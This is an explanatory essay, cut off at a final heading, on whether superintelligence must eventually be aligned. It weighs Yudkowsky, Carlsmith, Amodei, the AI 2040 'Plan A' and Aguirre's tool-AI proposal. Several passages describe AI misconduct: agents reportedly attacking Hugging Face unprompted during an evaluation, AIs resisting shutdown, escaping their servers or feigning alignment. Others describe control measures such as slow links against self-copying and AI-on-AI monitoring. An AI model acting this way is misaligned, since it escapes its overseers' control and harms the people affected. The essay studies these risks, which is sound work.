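# The argument that superintelligence must eventually be aligned, whatever early AI achieves

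## The argument and the terms it uses

Many researchers who worry about advanced AI expect a period in which AI systems are roughly as capable as skilled people, or somewhat more so, and reliable enough for important jobs, but nobody has yet built anything far beyond human ability. They disagree about how to use that period. Some would use these systems for alignment research, which is work on making the next, more capable generation of AI safe. Others would have them repair the world's software, check that states comply with treaties, or help rival governments reach agreements. If all of these other efforts succeed, is the danger from superintelligence over or only delayed?

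According to one influential argument, whatever early AI achieves can only delay the need to align superintelligence. The reasoning is that AI grows more capable, the cost of building it falls and rivals compete, so sooner or later someone builds a superintelligence, and from then on survival depends on whether that system is aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the earliest writers on the subject, have each put forward a version. The argument's strength depends largely on what "must" and "eventually" mean.

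### Superintelligence, alignment and security

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, defines superintelligent AI in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* as AI that is far better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task where such superiority is possible. A system that only just meets this definition counts, though it would be far less capable than the most powerful AI possible. The argument chiefly concerns superintelligent *agents*, systems that use a sophisticated model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of fairly long-term goals.

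An AI is *aligned* if it does not seek power against the intentions of its developers and users, and *misaligned* if it does. Seeking power includes resisting shutdown, escaping from the computers on which it runs, lying about its own abilities and harming people to stay in control. If enough of this happens and nobody corrects it, misaligned AIs become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Carlsmith calls this loss of control. He stresses that it does not require a single coordinated revolt. Many AIs with different aims could fight and trade with one another and still end up collectively holding all the power.

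The definition is narrow on purpose. If a dictator orders an AI general to invade a neighbouring country and it obeys, the AI is aligned, because it did what its user intended. "Aligned" therefore does not mean "good", and a world of aligned AI could still be terrible for other reasons.

*Early trustworthy AI* is AI near or somewhat above human level that people can rely on for important work before superintelligence exists. Carlsmith calls systems at about this level a key source of hope, since they might be capable enough to radically improve the safety situation without being full superintelligences.

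The last basic term is *existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord's name for a state in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Existential risks, the subject of Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), are those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or through an irreversible collapse or dystopia. *What is existential security?*, a summary of Ord's account with commentary, adds that the total risk across all time must be low. *Buying time*, by contrast, means postponing the first superintelligence without removing the danger it would pose. A world that has postponed superintelligence by ten years may face very little risk during those years and still be far from existential security. The dispute is about which of these two conditions early AI could bring about if people used it for something other than alignment.

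### What early AI could do besides alignment research

The clearest working example of defence is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In April 2026 the company gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could find the flaws in their own software before attackers had comparable tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by late May. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to the maintainers of open-source software had patches. In June the company opened the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). These are Anthropic's own figures, and they show that a model can be useful for defence, which is a lower standard than being trustworthy. Anthropic's reason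 for hurrying matters more for the argument. It expected many other developers to have equally capable models soon, so the head start that Glasswing gives defenders is temporary.

Verification is further from practice. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak secrets. Its later piece, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes how such an inspector might work. Two parties jointly engage an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through all of one party's confidential records and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its conclusions to both parties, along with whether it had enough access to reach them, and the operators delete the records from its servers. This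 lets the second party check a promise by the first without seeing the records. Forethought ranks this among the harder designs because the useful versions need very high reliability, and the most ambitious ones would need proof that the hardware runs the agreed program and cannot leak anything.

The same piece proposes a design for coordination in which each side in a negotiation tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which has access to everyone's private information and can search for deals that every side would accept. Low-stakes trials are possible with present systems, but the security that a negotiation between great powers would require does not exist yet, and a party will sometimes still gain by misleading the mediator. Carlsmith also observes that if governments could already agree to a pause but lack the political will, it is unclear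 how much AI labour on its own would help.

### Avoiding, handling and solving the problem

Carlsmith measures outcomes against two goals. The first is safety, which means no loss of control. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases and much faster science. Failing on safety means failing on the alignment problem, and there are three ways not to fail.

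People *avoid* the problem if they don't build superintelligent agents, as is the case today. They might still get most of the benefits from narrower systems, large numbers of fast AIs only somewhat smarter than people, or high-fidelity emulations of human brains.

They *handle* the problem if they build superintelligent agents and keep control of them, but never become able to use the agents' main abilities safely. For example, they might be able to use the agents only for mathematics, or only inside a very restrictive environment.

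They *solve* it if they build superintelligent agents, keep control, gain the main benefits, and can safely get the agents to do the valuable things they are capable of. Some would still consider this standard modest, since it requires neither "permanent safety" nor "fully competitive safety", two stronger conditions that Carlsmith sets aside.

A world that uses early AI for defence, inspection and diplomacy, and builds nothing stronger, is an avoiding world, however well the work goes. Carlsmith points out that avoidance must be kept up. Either people prevent superintelligent agents from ever coming into existence, or avoidance ends at some point and the world then handles the problem or fails. He therefore asks whether a strategy that secures safety without the benefits is sustainable. He raises a similar question about milestones such as a global pause or a safe automated researcher. Reaching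 one is an achievement, but his account leaves open what comes next, and a plan has to include that step.

### The argument in numbered form

*Diffusion* is growth in the number of actors able to build a given level of AI, as costs fall and knowledge spreads. *Restraint* is any arrangement, voluntary or enforced, that keeps actors from building AI they could build.

- **P1.** Superintelligence is feasible, and AI capability keeps rising towards it.
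- **P2.** The means to build it spread.
- **P3.** Some of those who can build it will want to.
- **P4.** No restraint stops all of them for ever.
- **C1.** Hence someone eventually builds superintelligence.
- **P5.** A misaligned superintelligence is catastrophic whatever defences exist.
- **C2.** Hence the superintelligence must be an aligned one, and other uses of early AI only buy time.

P1 to P4 are about whether superintelligence gets built. P2 matters mainly because it supports P3 and P4. As more actors gain the ability to build superintelligence, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to and harder for anyone to stop them all. P4 rules out only *permanent restraint*, meaning restraint that never fails. It allows that restraint could work for a long time and against nearly everyone, since it requires only one lapse involving one capable actor. An agreement to wait until researchers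 know how to align a superintelligence, and then build it, is consistent with both P4 and the conclusion, because it assumes that superintelligence will eventually be aligned.

P5 makes a strong claim about what happens afterwards. "Whatever defences exist" has to cover patched software, stockpiled vaccines, armies on alert, and confinement. Carlsmith's category of handling allows for a superintelligence that would take power if it could, but whose keepers prevent it from doing so. Taken literally, P5 rules this out, at least as a lasting arrangement. P5 concerns only the defences that people and early AI could prepare. Whether aligned superintelligences could hold a misaligned one in check is a separate question, which affects how much a solution to alignment would achieve.

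Each of the other uses of early AI could weaken a particular premise. Forethought's list of promising tools includes better information security, which would slow the theft and spread of powerful models and so works against P2. Negotiation tools could give rivals something they prefer to a race, which bears on P3. Treaty verification is meant to make P4 false, or at least to make restraint last longer. Hardened software and early detection of new pathogens bear on P5 because they remove means that a misaligned AI might use against people. A defender of the argument can grant that all these tools are valuable, but must show that none of them, alone or together, makes a premise false for good. Someone who rejects the argument needs to show only that one indispensable premise fails.

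In C2, "only" means that the other uses cannot replace alignment. They may still help to achieve alignment if researchers use the extra time to work on it, and P1 to P5 do not imply that extra time has little value.

### What "must" means

The "must" in C2 means that humanity will survive the arrival of superintelligence only if the superintelligence is aligned. It does not imply that anyone will succeed in aligning it. A person who thought alignment impossible could accept all five premises and conclude that humanity will lose control.

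The reasoning in Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* has the same conditional form. Making AI safe takes time, and a civilisation will fail if it doesn't have enough time at each stage of development to make sure that the next stage won't destroy it. He divides the requirements for success into three factors. *Safety progress* raises the level of capability that developers can reach safely, *risk evaluation* identifies that level, and *capability restraint* keeps them below it. How much safety progress is enough depends on technical facts that nobody chooses, such as how readily ordinary training methods produce AIs that scheme against their developers. The condition applies even if it is very hard to meet, and Carlsmith is troubled by how many approaches seem to have no plan except to die if the problem is hard.

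The condition also doesn't specify who should do the aligning or when. For example, Carlsmith quotes the January 2024 strategy statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to the statement, the institute's leaders thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They preferred to enhance human intelligence first and let the resulting smarter people work out alignment. As Carlsmith understands the plan, a global pause would come before the enhancement. The plan's supporters therefore accept something very close to C2 but reject most present attempts to satisfy it. The argument alone doesn't establish that a laboratory should spend its early AI on alignment research this year, because that also depends on how long the wait will be.

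### Three readings of "eventually"

C1 is the claim that someone eventually builds superintelligence. "Eventually" could mean within years, within decades, or at any point in the future, and what P2 and P4 have to establish differs in each case.

If the argument means *within years*, its premises must say that people will soon be able to build superintelligence and that restraint either never starts or breaks down quickly. Carlsmith thinks people may well be building superintelligent agents quite soon. He also makes a point about restraint that fits this reading. A developer that slows down on its own can use up only its lead over the others before it falls behind, and in a close race that lead may be very small.

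*Within decades*, restraint may work for a while, but not for several decades. Carlsmith expects that a halt that long would be difficult to sustain because many actors could develop AI unsafely, a party to the agreement might withdraw after a change of political leadership, and limits on research into algorithms are hard to verify, since that research can advance without visible construction.

If "eventually" means *at some time without limit*, the premises need no claim about speed. Their support comes from arithmetic. Suppose that restraint, if it has held until now, has the same probability *r* of breaking down each year. The probability that it lasts *n* years is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, however small *r* is. Ord makes the equivalent calculation for existential risk. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average.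 But the result depends on the risk staying constant. If it starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 90%. *What is existential security?* adds a case in which the risk stays at one in 100 trillion per year, which comes to about 1% over a trillion years. So even on this reading, the remark that nothing lasts for ever does not establish P4. P4 also needs the claim that the risk of breakdown neither starts out negligible nor keeps falling fast enough for restraint to last.

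The readings lead to very different advice. If superintelligence is a few years off whatever anyone does, trustworthy AI labour is scarce and aligning a superintelligence is urgent, so any time the best systems spend on treaty verification is taken from the task on which survival depends. If it is decades off, governments could first use early AI to patch software and build a system of inspection, and researchers could then work on alignment under that protection, with far better tools than they have now. If it comes eventually, with no limit on when, C2 remains true even when the first superintelligence is ten thousand years away. C2 then gives hardly any guidance about the present decade, and people might reasonably leave the problem to descendants who know more. One reader of Carlsmith's essay on milestones suggested a goal that suits this case, an "endgame" in which AI poses almost no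 existential risk, either permanently or for as long as people need to work out carefully what should come next. A restraint that held for three centuries might meet that standard and still fail in the end, as it would if P4 is true.

People can easily slide from one reading to another in conversation. For example, someone asks why no treaty could hold off superintelligence and is told that every treaty in history has lapsed or could lapse. That answer supports C1 without a time limit. The speaker often then concludes that early AI should be used for alignment research first, but this recommendation depends on a claim about years or decades, which such a general point about the history of treaties does not support.

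## The case that early AI can only delay the problem

### Why a weak, safe system is not enough

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. The systems he fears are much smarter than people, so the list is about superintelligence, though he uses the term AGI. In points 4 to 7, he explains why a developer can't escape the problem by declining to build such a system or by building something too weak to do harm.

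Declining to build AGI won't work, he argues, because GPUs (the chips that train and run most AI) are everywhere and researchers keep improving their algorithms and publishing the results. Over time, increasingly weak actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power become able to build it. He writes that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He doesn't derive these numbers. Different ones wouldn't undermine the argument, though they might make the problem less urgent. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they postpone the deadline without removing it.

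Yudkowsky allows one exception to the deadline, which is a complete halt to progress in both computer hardware and software across the whole Earth. *AGI Ruin* therefore does not go as far as P4, the premise that no restraint stops everyone for ever. In 2022 he saw little sign of even partial cooperation, because people who openly scorned talk of AI safety led some of the largest AI groups. That observation concerned the politics of the time, which could change.

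Building a weak system fails for a related reason. If a careful laboratory builds a system that can do only harmless jobs, its competitors are still free to build the dangerous version, and one such as Facebook AI Research (as Meta's laboratory was then known) would do so within months. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge would be enough if people only wanted an object that does nothing dangerous.

He doesn't think alignment is impossible. He believes people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the methods that turned out to work. He also thinks ordinary science would solve the problem given a century and unlimited retries. But people have a deadline and must succeed on what he calls the first critical try, because a failure at a dangerous level of capability would leave nobody to try again. He thinks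 either constraint alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. Delay relaxes only the deadline, so even a civilisation with centuries to prepare would still face a first critical try, though it might by then have something closer to the textbook.

Yudkowsky also sets a low bar for success. He would accept a system that performs one world-changing engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he says the problem counts as solved if anyone survives, whatever the method. This standard is much weaker than requiring alignment, and handling the problem, in Carlsmith's terms, would be enough to meet it. Yudkowsky expects any attempt to confine a misaligned superintelligence to fail, but that is a separate claim about how capable these systems will be.

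### Pivotal acts

In 2022 Yudkowsky thought the way out was a *pivotal act*, a very large task, carried out by an aligned AI, that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world. He doesn't recommend this. He chose it because every real candidate he knew of was too politically unacceptable to discuss, and because he thinks it takes slightly more power than a real pivotal act would. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking whether a method could align a system capable of shutting down every GPU. He thinks many clever proposals fail because the resulting system either couldn't do anything so powerful, or could and would be hard to align.

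In point 7, Yudkowsky claims that no weak system can perform a pivotal act. By a weak system he means one that is passively safe because it lacks the ability to do much damage. People can't stop all rival projects without AI, he says, because their rivals are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI therefore has to supply something its users couldn't have worked out, and it has to be powerful enough to overcome the opposition. A system like that could also do enormous harm, so its safety has to come from its design. He compares it to a nuclear core that melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

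Developers also can't use repeated practice to teach an AI to burn all the GPUs safely. They can train it on millions of cheap, safe attempts at small tasks, but they can't let it fail a thousand times at this one, if only because other people would notice. The AI's good behaviour would have to carry over from the safe training tasks to a dangerous one it had never performed.

By this standard, none of the uses of early AI described earlier is pivotal. Yudkowsky's example of a weak act is to have GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on social media to improve public debate. He thinks that would be "cool" but that another laboratory would still destroy the world six months later. He would presumably say the same about patching software, since secure servers in one country don't prevent a project in another from training a stronger model.

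He has two grounds for the claim: people have looked for a weak pivotal act without finding one, and stopping every other project takes a lot of power. The failed search is limited evidence, because people were looking for a single decisive act. The point about power assumes that rivals will resist. If two governments would each accept a halt but neither could check that the other was complying, an inspector they both trusted would remove that obstacle without overpowering anyone. A defender of point 7 can answer that governments with the will to do this could start now with human inspectors. Still, point 7 is much more convincing against a laboratory hoping to impose its will on the world than against a plan that the main rivals have agreed to.

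There is also a large range of ability between a system that is safe because it is weak and one that could burn every GPU. AI at the level of the best human scientists falls in that range. Such systems would not be passively safe, but the people running them might control them well enough to get useful work out of them. Most current plans for early AI rely on systems in this range.

Yudkowsky has since turned from pivotal acts to agreements between governments. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares argued for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Aaron Scher, who works at the same institute, sets out a treaty for such a halt in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. Yudkowsky now in effect advocates what point 4 treats as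 an exception. This is still consistent with C2, but it means the argument's best-known defender now considers restraint the most important thing to work on.

### Whether technology makes superintelligence inevitable

Yudkowsky's deadline assumes that research continues. Bostrom proposed a more general principle, the *technological completion conjecture*, in works from 2009 and 2014. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the claim that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development continues. Superintelligence is presumably one of those capabilities, so if the conjecture is true and development continues, people will eventually be able to build it.

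The conjecture is that people will obtain every possible capability if development efforts continue. P4 is, roughly, the claim that nobody can permanently stop AI development. The conjecture cannot support P4 on its own, because it does not imply that efforts will continue. If restraint did hold permanently, the conjecture would imply nothing about superintelligence.

The conjecture's condition that efforts do not cease could refer to science as a whole or to efforts towards each particular technology. On the first reading, a ban on AI research would leave the condition met, because the rest of science would continue. The conjecture would then imply that people will gain the means to build superintelligence despite the ban, perhaps because better chips and better mathematics make it easy to build. That may be true, but it is a specific claim about spillovers between fields and needs its own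 evidence. On the second reading, a successful ban puts superintelligence outside the conjecture's scope. The natural reason for believing the conjecture is that people who keep searching eventually find whatever there is to find, and this supports only the second reading.

The conjecture also concerns only what people will be able to build, so it supports P1, that superintelligence is feasible and capability keeps rising, much better than it supports P3, that someone who can build it will want to. It also implies that if research continued without a catastrophe, people would obtain equipment good enough to detect a secret data centre and, if physics allows one, a reliable method for aligning superintelligence. The danger is that superintelligence may come first, and the conjecture doesn't help in judging whether it will.

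### Why Amodei considered stopping untenable

Defending P4 for the next few years requires showing that the people now building AI can't be stopped. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tries to show this near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

His first reason is that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and raw computation. He says its creation was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor, or perhaps even once they learned to control fire. He argues that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on. He can't see how anyone could persuade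 them to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a deal.

Amodei also describes what he calls the trap, in which even mild measures have trouble getting through the political system because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. Anthropic had lobbied for controls on chip exports and for what he considers judicious regulation, and American policymakers had largely rejected both. The conclusion suits Amodei because he runs a company that builds these systems, but that doesn't affect whether his reasons are good.

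These reasons support P2 and P3 better than P4. The remark about fire is rhetorical, since almost any modern technology was inevitable in that sense and governments still prevent people from building some of them. The lack of enforcement does support P4, but Amodei's own proposal counts against him here. He wants democracies to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, giving the democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He adds in a footnote that chip export controls are simple and "appear to mostly just work". But if a few governments can keep chips away from a state as powerful as China, control over chips is a means of enforcement, and two governments could agree to use it on each other. Amodei's case is therefore strong against a unilateral stop, or a stop by democracies alone, and much weaker against an agreement that covers the chip supply.

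By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that companies must slow the improvement of their models, though not halt it. One reason he gives is that AI had started to help build its own successors, which made progress drastically faster from about that summer. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, although nobody had asked them to. He proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also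 insists that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he still favours restrictions on chips.

The change matters because the earlier essay had ruled out substantial slowing as well as stopping. Someone who had thought both untenable came to think one of them necessary within a year, after the evidence about risk changed. Estimates of what is politically possible can evidently change quickly, and P4 requires predicting politics for as long as restraint would have to last.

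Amodei's plan for the extra time still fits the argument. He thinks the pauses proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak models of that period. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, provide rich evidence about how alignment goes wrong. He expects that if researchers spent even one or two extra years on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk.

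### Plan A: a delay with an end date

Amodei hopes for a year or two, while the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, would aim for about ten. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its sequel, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a policy called Plan A, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers this as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

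The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text but speaks only for himself, explains the main provisions in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China that works even if each side expects the other to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous amounts of electricity that large data centres use. They would move nearly all of these chips to licensed sites, where each side could audit what the other was running. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it would take only one or two years to develop.

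Under the agreement, companies train steadily stronger AI systems from the early 2030s. They do this inside the licensed data centres, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. The governments also try to slow improvements in algorithms, so that most of the progress comes from computing power, which they can count. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the greatest human experts. Very large numbers of these systems then work on alignment, while others cure diseases and expand the economy. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's economy as roughly doubling every year. This matters for P3 because rivals growing this fast under a deal have much less to gain by breaking it.

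Because these systems may not be aligned, the plan relies on *control*, which means arranging things so that an AI can't do serious harm even if it wants to. The data centres have such slow connections to the outside that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything it does and report suspicious behaviour to people. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned systems under tight confinement to learn how far they would get. The AI experts in the data centre first help make themselves trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. Only after that do they spend tens of billions of researcher-years on aligning superintelligence.

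Point 13 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is an objection to this step. He argues that many of the alignment problems of superintelligence won't appear in weaker systems. His example is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If that problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the others will appear only after it. A decade of research on systems at the level of human experts might therefore leave half the problems undiscovered. The defence of this step relies partly on the sheer quantity of research and partly on a hope that the research would produce a different kind of AI, more mathematical than today's, whose alignment people could prove, without any claim to know that this would work.

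Alexander lists four reasons why the delay has to end.

- Agreements collapse. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the arrangement was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- A government that hid a small share of its chips could eventually produce a dangerous AI in secret. The authors estimate that this would take more than a decade.
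- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once a university-sized computer is enough to train a dangerous AI, no inspector can find every machine, and preventing this completely might require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.
- The world faces other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help to prevent. As researchers make AI safer, there comes a point at which further waiting costs more than it saves.

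In each case he concludes that the delay should last for years or decades, not centuries. The first three are reasons for P4 if "eventually" means within decades. The fourth concerns whether people should keep waiting, not whether they could, so it isn't a premise of the argument.

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the team behind Plan A gives its agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the annual risk *r* were constant, then (1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.52, and *r* would be about 6.3%. The agreement would then have about a 20% chance of lasting 25 years and a 4% chance of lasting 50. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agreements don't fail at a constant rate and an impaired deal might recover. Still, people who accept the 48% estimate have reason to want the work finished in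 about a decade.

Friedman's own objection is to how the deal starts. He says a scenario can't test a policy if it simply assumes the political transformation the policy depends on, and individual authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 3% to 15%. His criticism applies at least as much to a complete shutdown, which would require more from the same governments.

The end of the scenario supports the argument less than the beginning does. Around 2040, once researchers are very sure that the expert-level systems are aligned, governments give those systems the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons and the agreement itself, while people go on making ordinary policy. The dangers of waiting then mostly disappear, because most of them come from people who break deals or start wars. The systems begin an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, but Alexander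 says this is for the sake of the narrative, and that he would let the AIs take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be certain. AI that is aligned but well short of superintelligent could therefore hold off superintelligence for sixty years or more. Yudkowsky's deadline would no longer apply, although nobody had yet aligned a superintelligence. People would still have to align the weaker AI first, but that would be much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

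### Plan S and the case for a longer halt

The AI Futures Project also sketches, in less detail, an alternative called Plan S, which is a shutdown of frontier AI development. Some supporters hope that a version of it would gain more than 25 years. In discussions after the release, the authors said they had included Plan S as a real option and that it might even be better than Plan A. These statements are noticeably less confident than the summary in Axios, and they suggest that the authors treat P4 as a judgement about likely outcomes, not a fixed principle.

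They prefer Plan A in large part because a vast workforce of AI systems would do the alignment research, whereas a shutdown would leave it to human researchers with whatever AI existed when the shutdown began. If the shutdown deal failed after fifteen years, the race would resume with less alignment progress than under Plan A. A shutdown might last longer than Plan A's agreement, since inspectors would have fewer working chips to watch, or it might fail sooner, since both countries would be giving up enormous economic gains.

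Some critics answer that people could use the extra decades to make themselves smarter. One of them suggested that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, in which case even ten more years of very fast research would not be enough. This critic would let the enhanced people decide whether to build superintelligence at all. One author replied that enhancement is only one of several ways to prepare the world better, along with better public understanding and reliable lie detectors, and that enhanced people might also race to build superintelligence, and do it faster. He thought it would take at least thirty years, and probably more than sixty, to raise the whole world's intelligence substantially. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If ten years of work by expert-level AI would solve it, a longer halt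 adds risk for little benefit, but if that work would not be enough, Plan A leads to an unaligned superintelligence in 2040.

Others think that Plan A puts too much weight on data centres. If researchers remain free to share ideas, someone may publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence runs on modest hardware, and controlling chips would then achieve little. One critic therefore wants criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, noting that the United States has long restricted what people may publish about nuclear weapons. Plan A already includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, its authors replied, and limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. They were open to stricter rules if governments had the will. Another participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned of such an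 algorithm and kept it from everyone else. Each could then run a superintelligence in secret, and neither would know whether the other had done so. The critic conceded that extinction would still be very likely within three years, but wanted the delay so that somebody might come up with a "miracle". His position accepts almost the whole argument, including the claim that restraint only buys time, and differs from Plan A mainly in not proposing how to use that time.

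Other proposals would limit the hardware itself. In one variant of Plan A, governments would sharply restrict the supply of computing power and let research on algorithms continue, slowed by the shortage of chips. Its proponent estimates that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years, and defenders of Plan A ranked it among about five plans that could compete with their own. A more drastic version would dismantle the factories and suppliers that make advanced chips. A government willing to sign Plan A might agree to this too, and the financial cost might not be much more than twice as large. Defenders of Plan A grant that this could be as good as their plan or better, but they worry about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 GPUs could be a decisive advantage in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, but it would give its owner little advantage under Plan A, because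 both governments would openly run far more.

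## The case that superintelligence can be left unbuilt

Plan A and most of its critics disagree about how long to postpone superintelligence. Others question why anyone should plan to build it at all. Some of them reject P4, the premise that no restraint stops everyone forever, and some think it doesn't matter whether P4 is true. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes forgoing superintelligence indefinitely and developing less dangerous kinds of AI instead. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban until two conditions hold, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty for such a ban. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, which would be a reason never to build one.

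### Tools without superintelligence

Aguirre describes AGI as a combination of three properties. A system has high *autonomy* if it can carry out long or complex tasks without much human oversight. It has high *generality* if it handles many kinds of task, including some that nobody trained it for, and high *intelligence* if it matches human experts at what it does best. AlphaFold matches experts at predicting the shapes of proteins, but that is its only job. A self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. Aguirre considers GPT-4 general, but not highly autonomous or as good as experts. He thinks people can probably manage systems that lack at least one of the properties. The worst dangers come from systems that have all three, and superintelligence is the extreme case.

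He would prevent superintelligence by limiting computation. Governments would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), which was more than anyone had used by March 2025. The count would include everything that contributed to a model's answers, so a developer couldn't evade the limit by using a huge model to train a small one. Governments would also forbid anyone to run a model at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which by his rough conversion takes about 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips then common in AI data centres. They could adjust both limits later.

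Limits on computing power are too blunt to stop AGI unless governments set them very low, so Aguirre would start with legal liability for AGI and add licensing later. A company that built a highly intelligent, general and autonomous system would have to pay for any harm it did, even if the company was not at fault, and executives could face personal penalties. The company could avoid this rule by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre hopes this would lead most companies to build safer systems.

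Aguirre disputes P3 as much as P4. P3, the premise that some capable actors will want to build superintelligence, seems obvious as long as companies and governments expect it to make them powerful. Aguirre argues that it would instead take power from its owners. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The bylaws might require everyone to do what the fern wants, but the fern couldn't follow what the company was doing, and somebody would soon rewrite the bylaws. If the American and Chinese governments believed this, each would have a selfish reason to leave superintelligence unbuilt, and a treaty would mainly reassure each that the other had not changed its mind. Aguirre admits that outsiders have a poor record of stopping great powers from developing a technology they badly want, so his plan depends on persuasion. P3 would still hold if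 a few capable actors remained unpersuaded.

Aguirre wants *tool AI* instead of AGI. Tool AI can be very capable but stays under human control because it doesn't combine all three properties. He thinks people would lose surprisingly little. Medical researchers with excellent narrow tools could do much of what people hope AGI will do, and such tools can need little computation to train. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. Developers could also connect several limited systems, none of them close to AGI, and let people inspect what passes between them. He accepts that cures for diseases would arrive later and calls this a real loss. But if some great benefit does require AGI, people can still get it later if they wait, and they may not get another try if they rush and fail.

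Aguirre concedes that his line between tools and AGI is hard to maintain. Improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. When he wrote, autonomy lagged behind the other two, and the big companies were already spending heavily to develop it. By 2026 OpenAI's agents were autonomous enough to attack Hugging Face without being told to.

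The computing limits also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to the most capable systems, after ten years a developer would need only about 10²³ FLOP to match a system that had once taken 10²⁷. Governments would have to lower the limit almost ten-thousandfold to keep it equally strict.

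Although Aguirre calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate", he doesn't ask for a permanent ban. He accepts that humanity might eventually decide to build controllable AGI, or even to let machines run the world, if it understood the science well enough and made the decision together. The limits would have to last until then. If people decided to build superintelligence, they would first have to learn how to align it (C2). If they decided against it, the limits would have to keep working as long as the decision stood, and P4 would matter again.

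### Halting until superintelligence is safe

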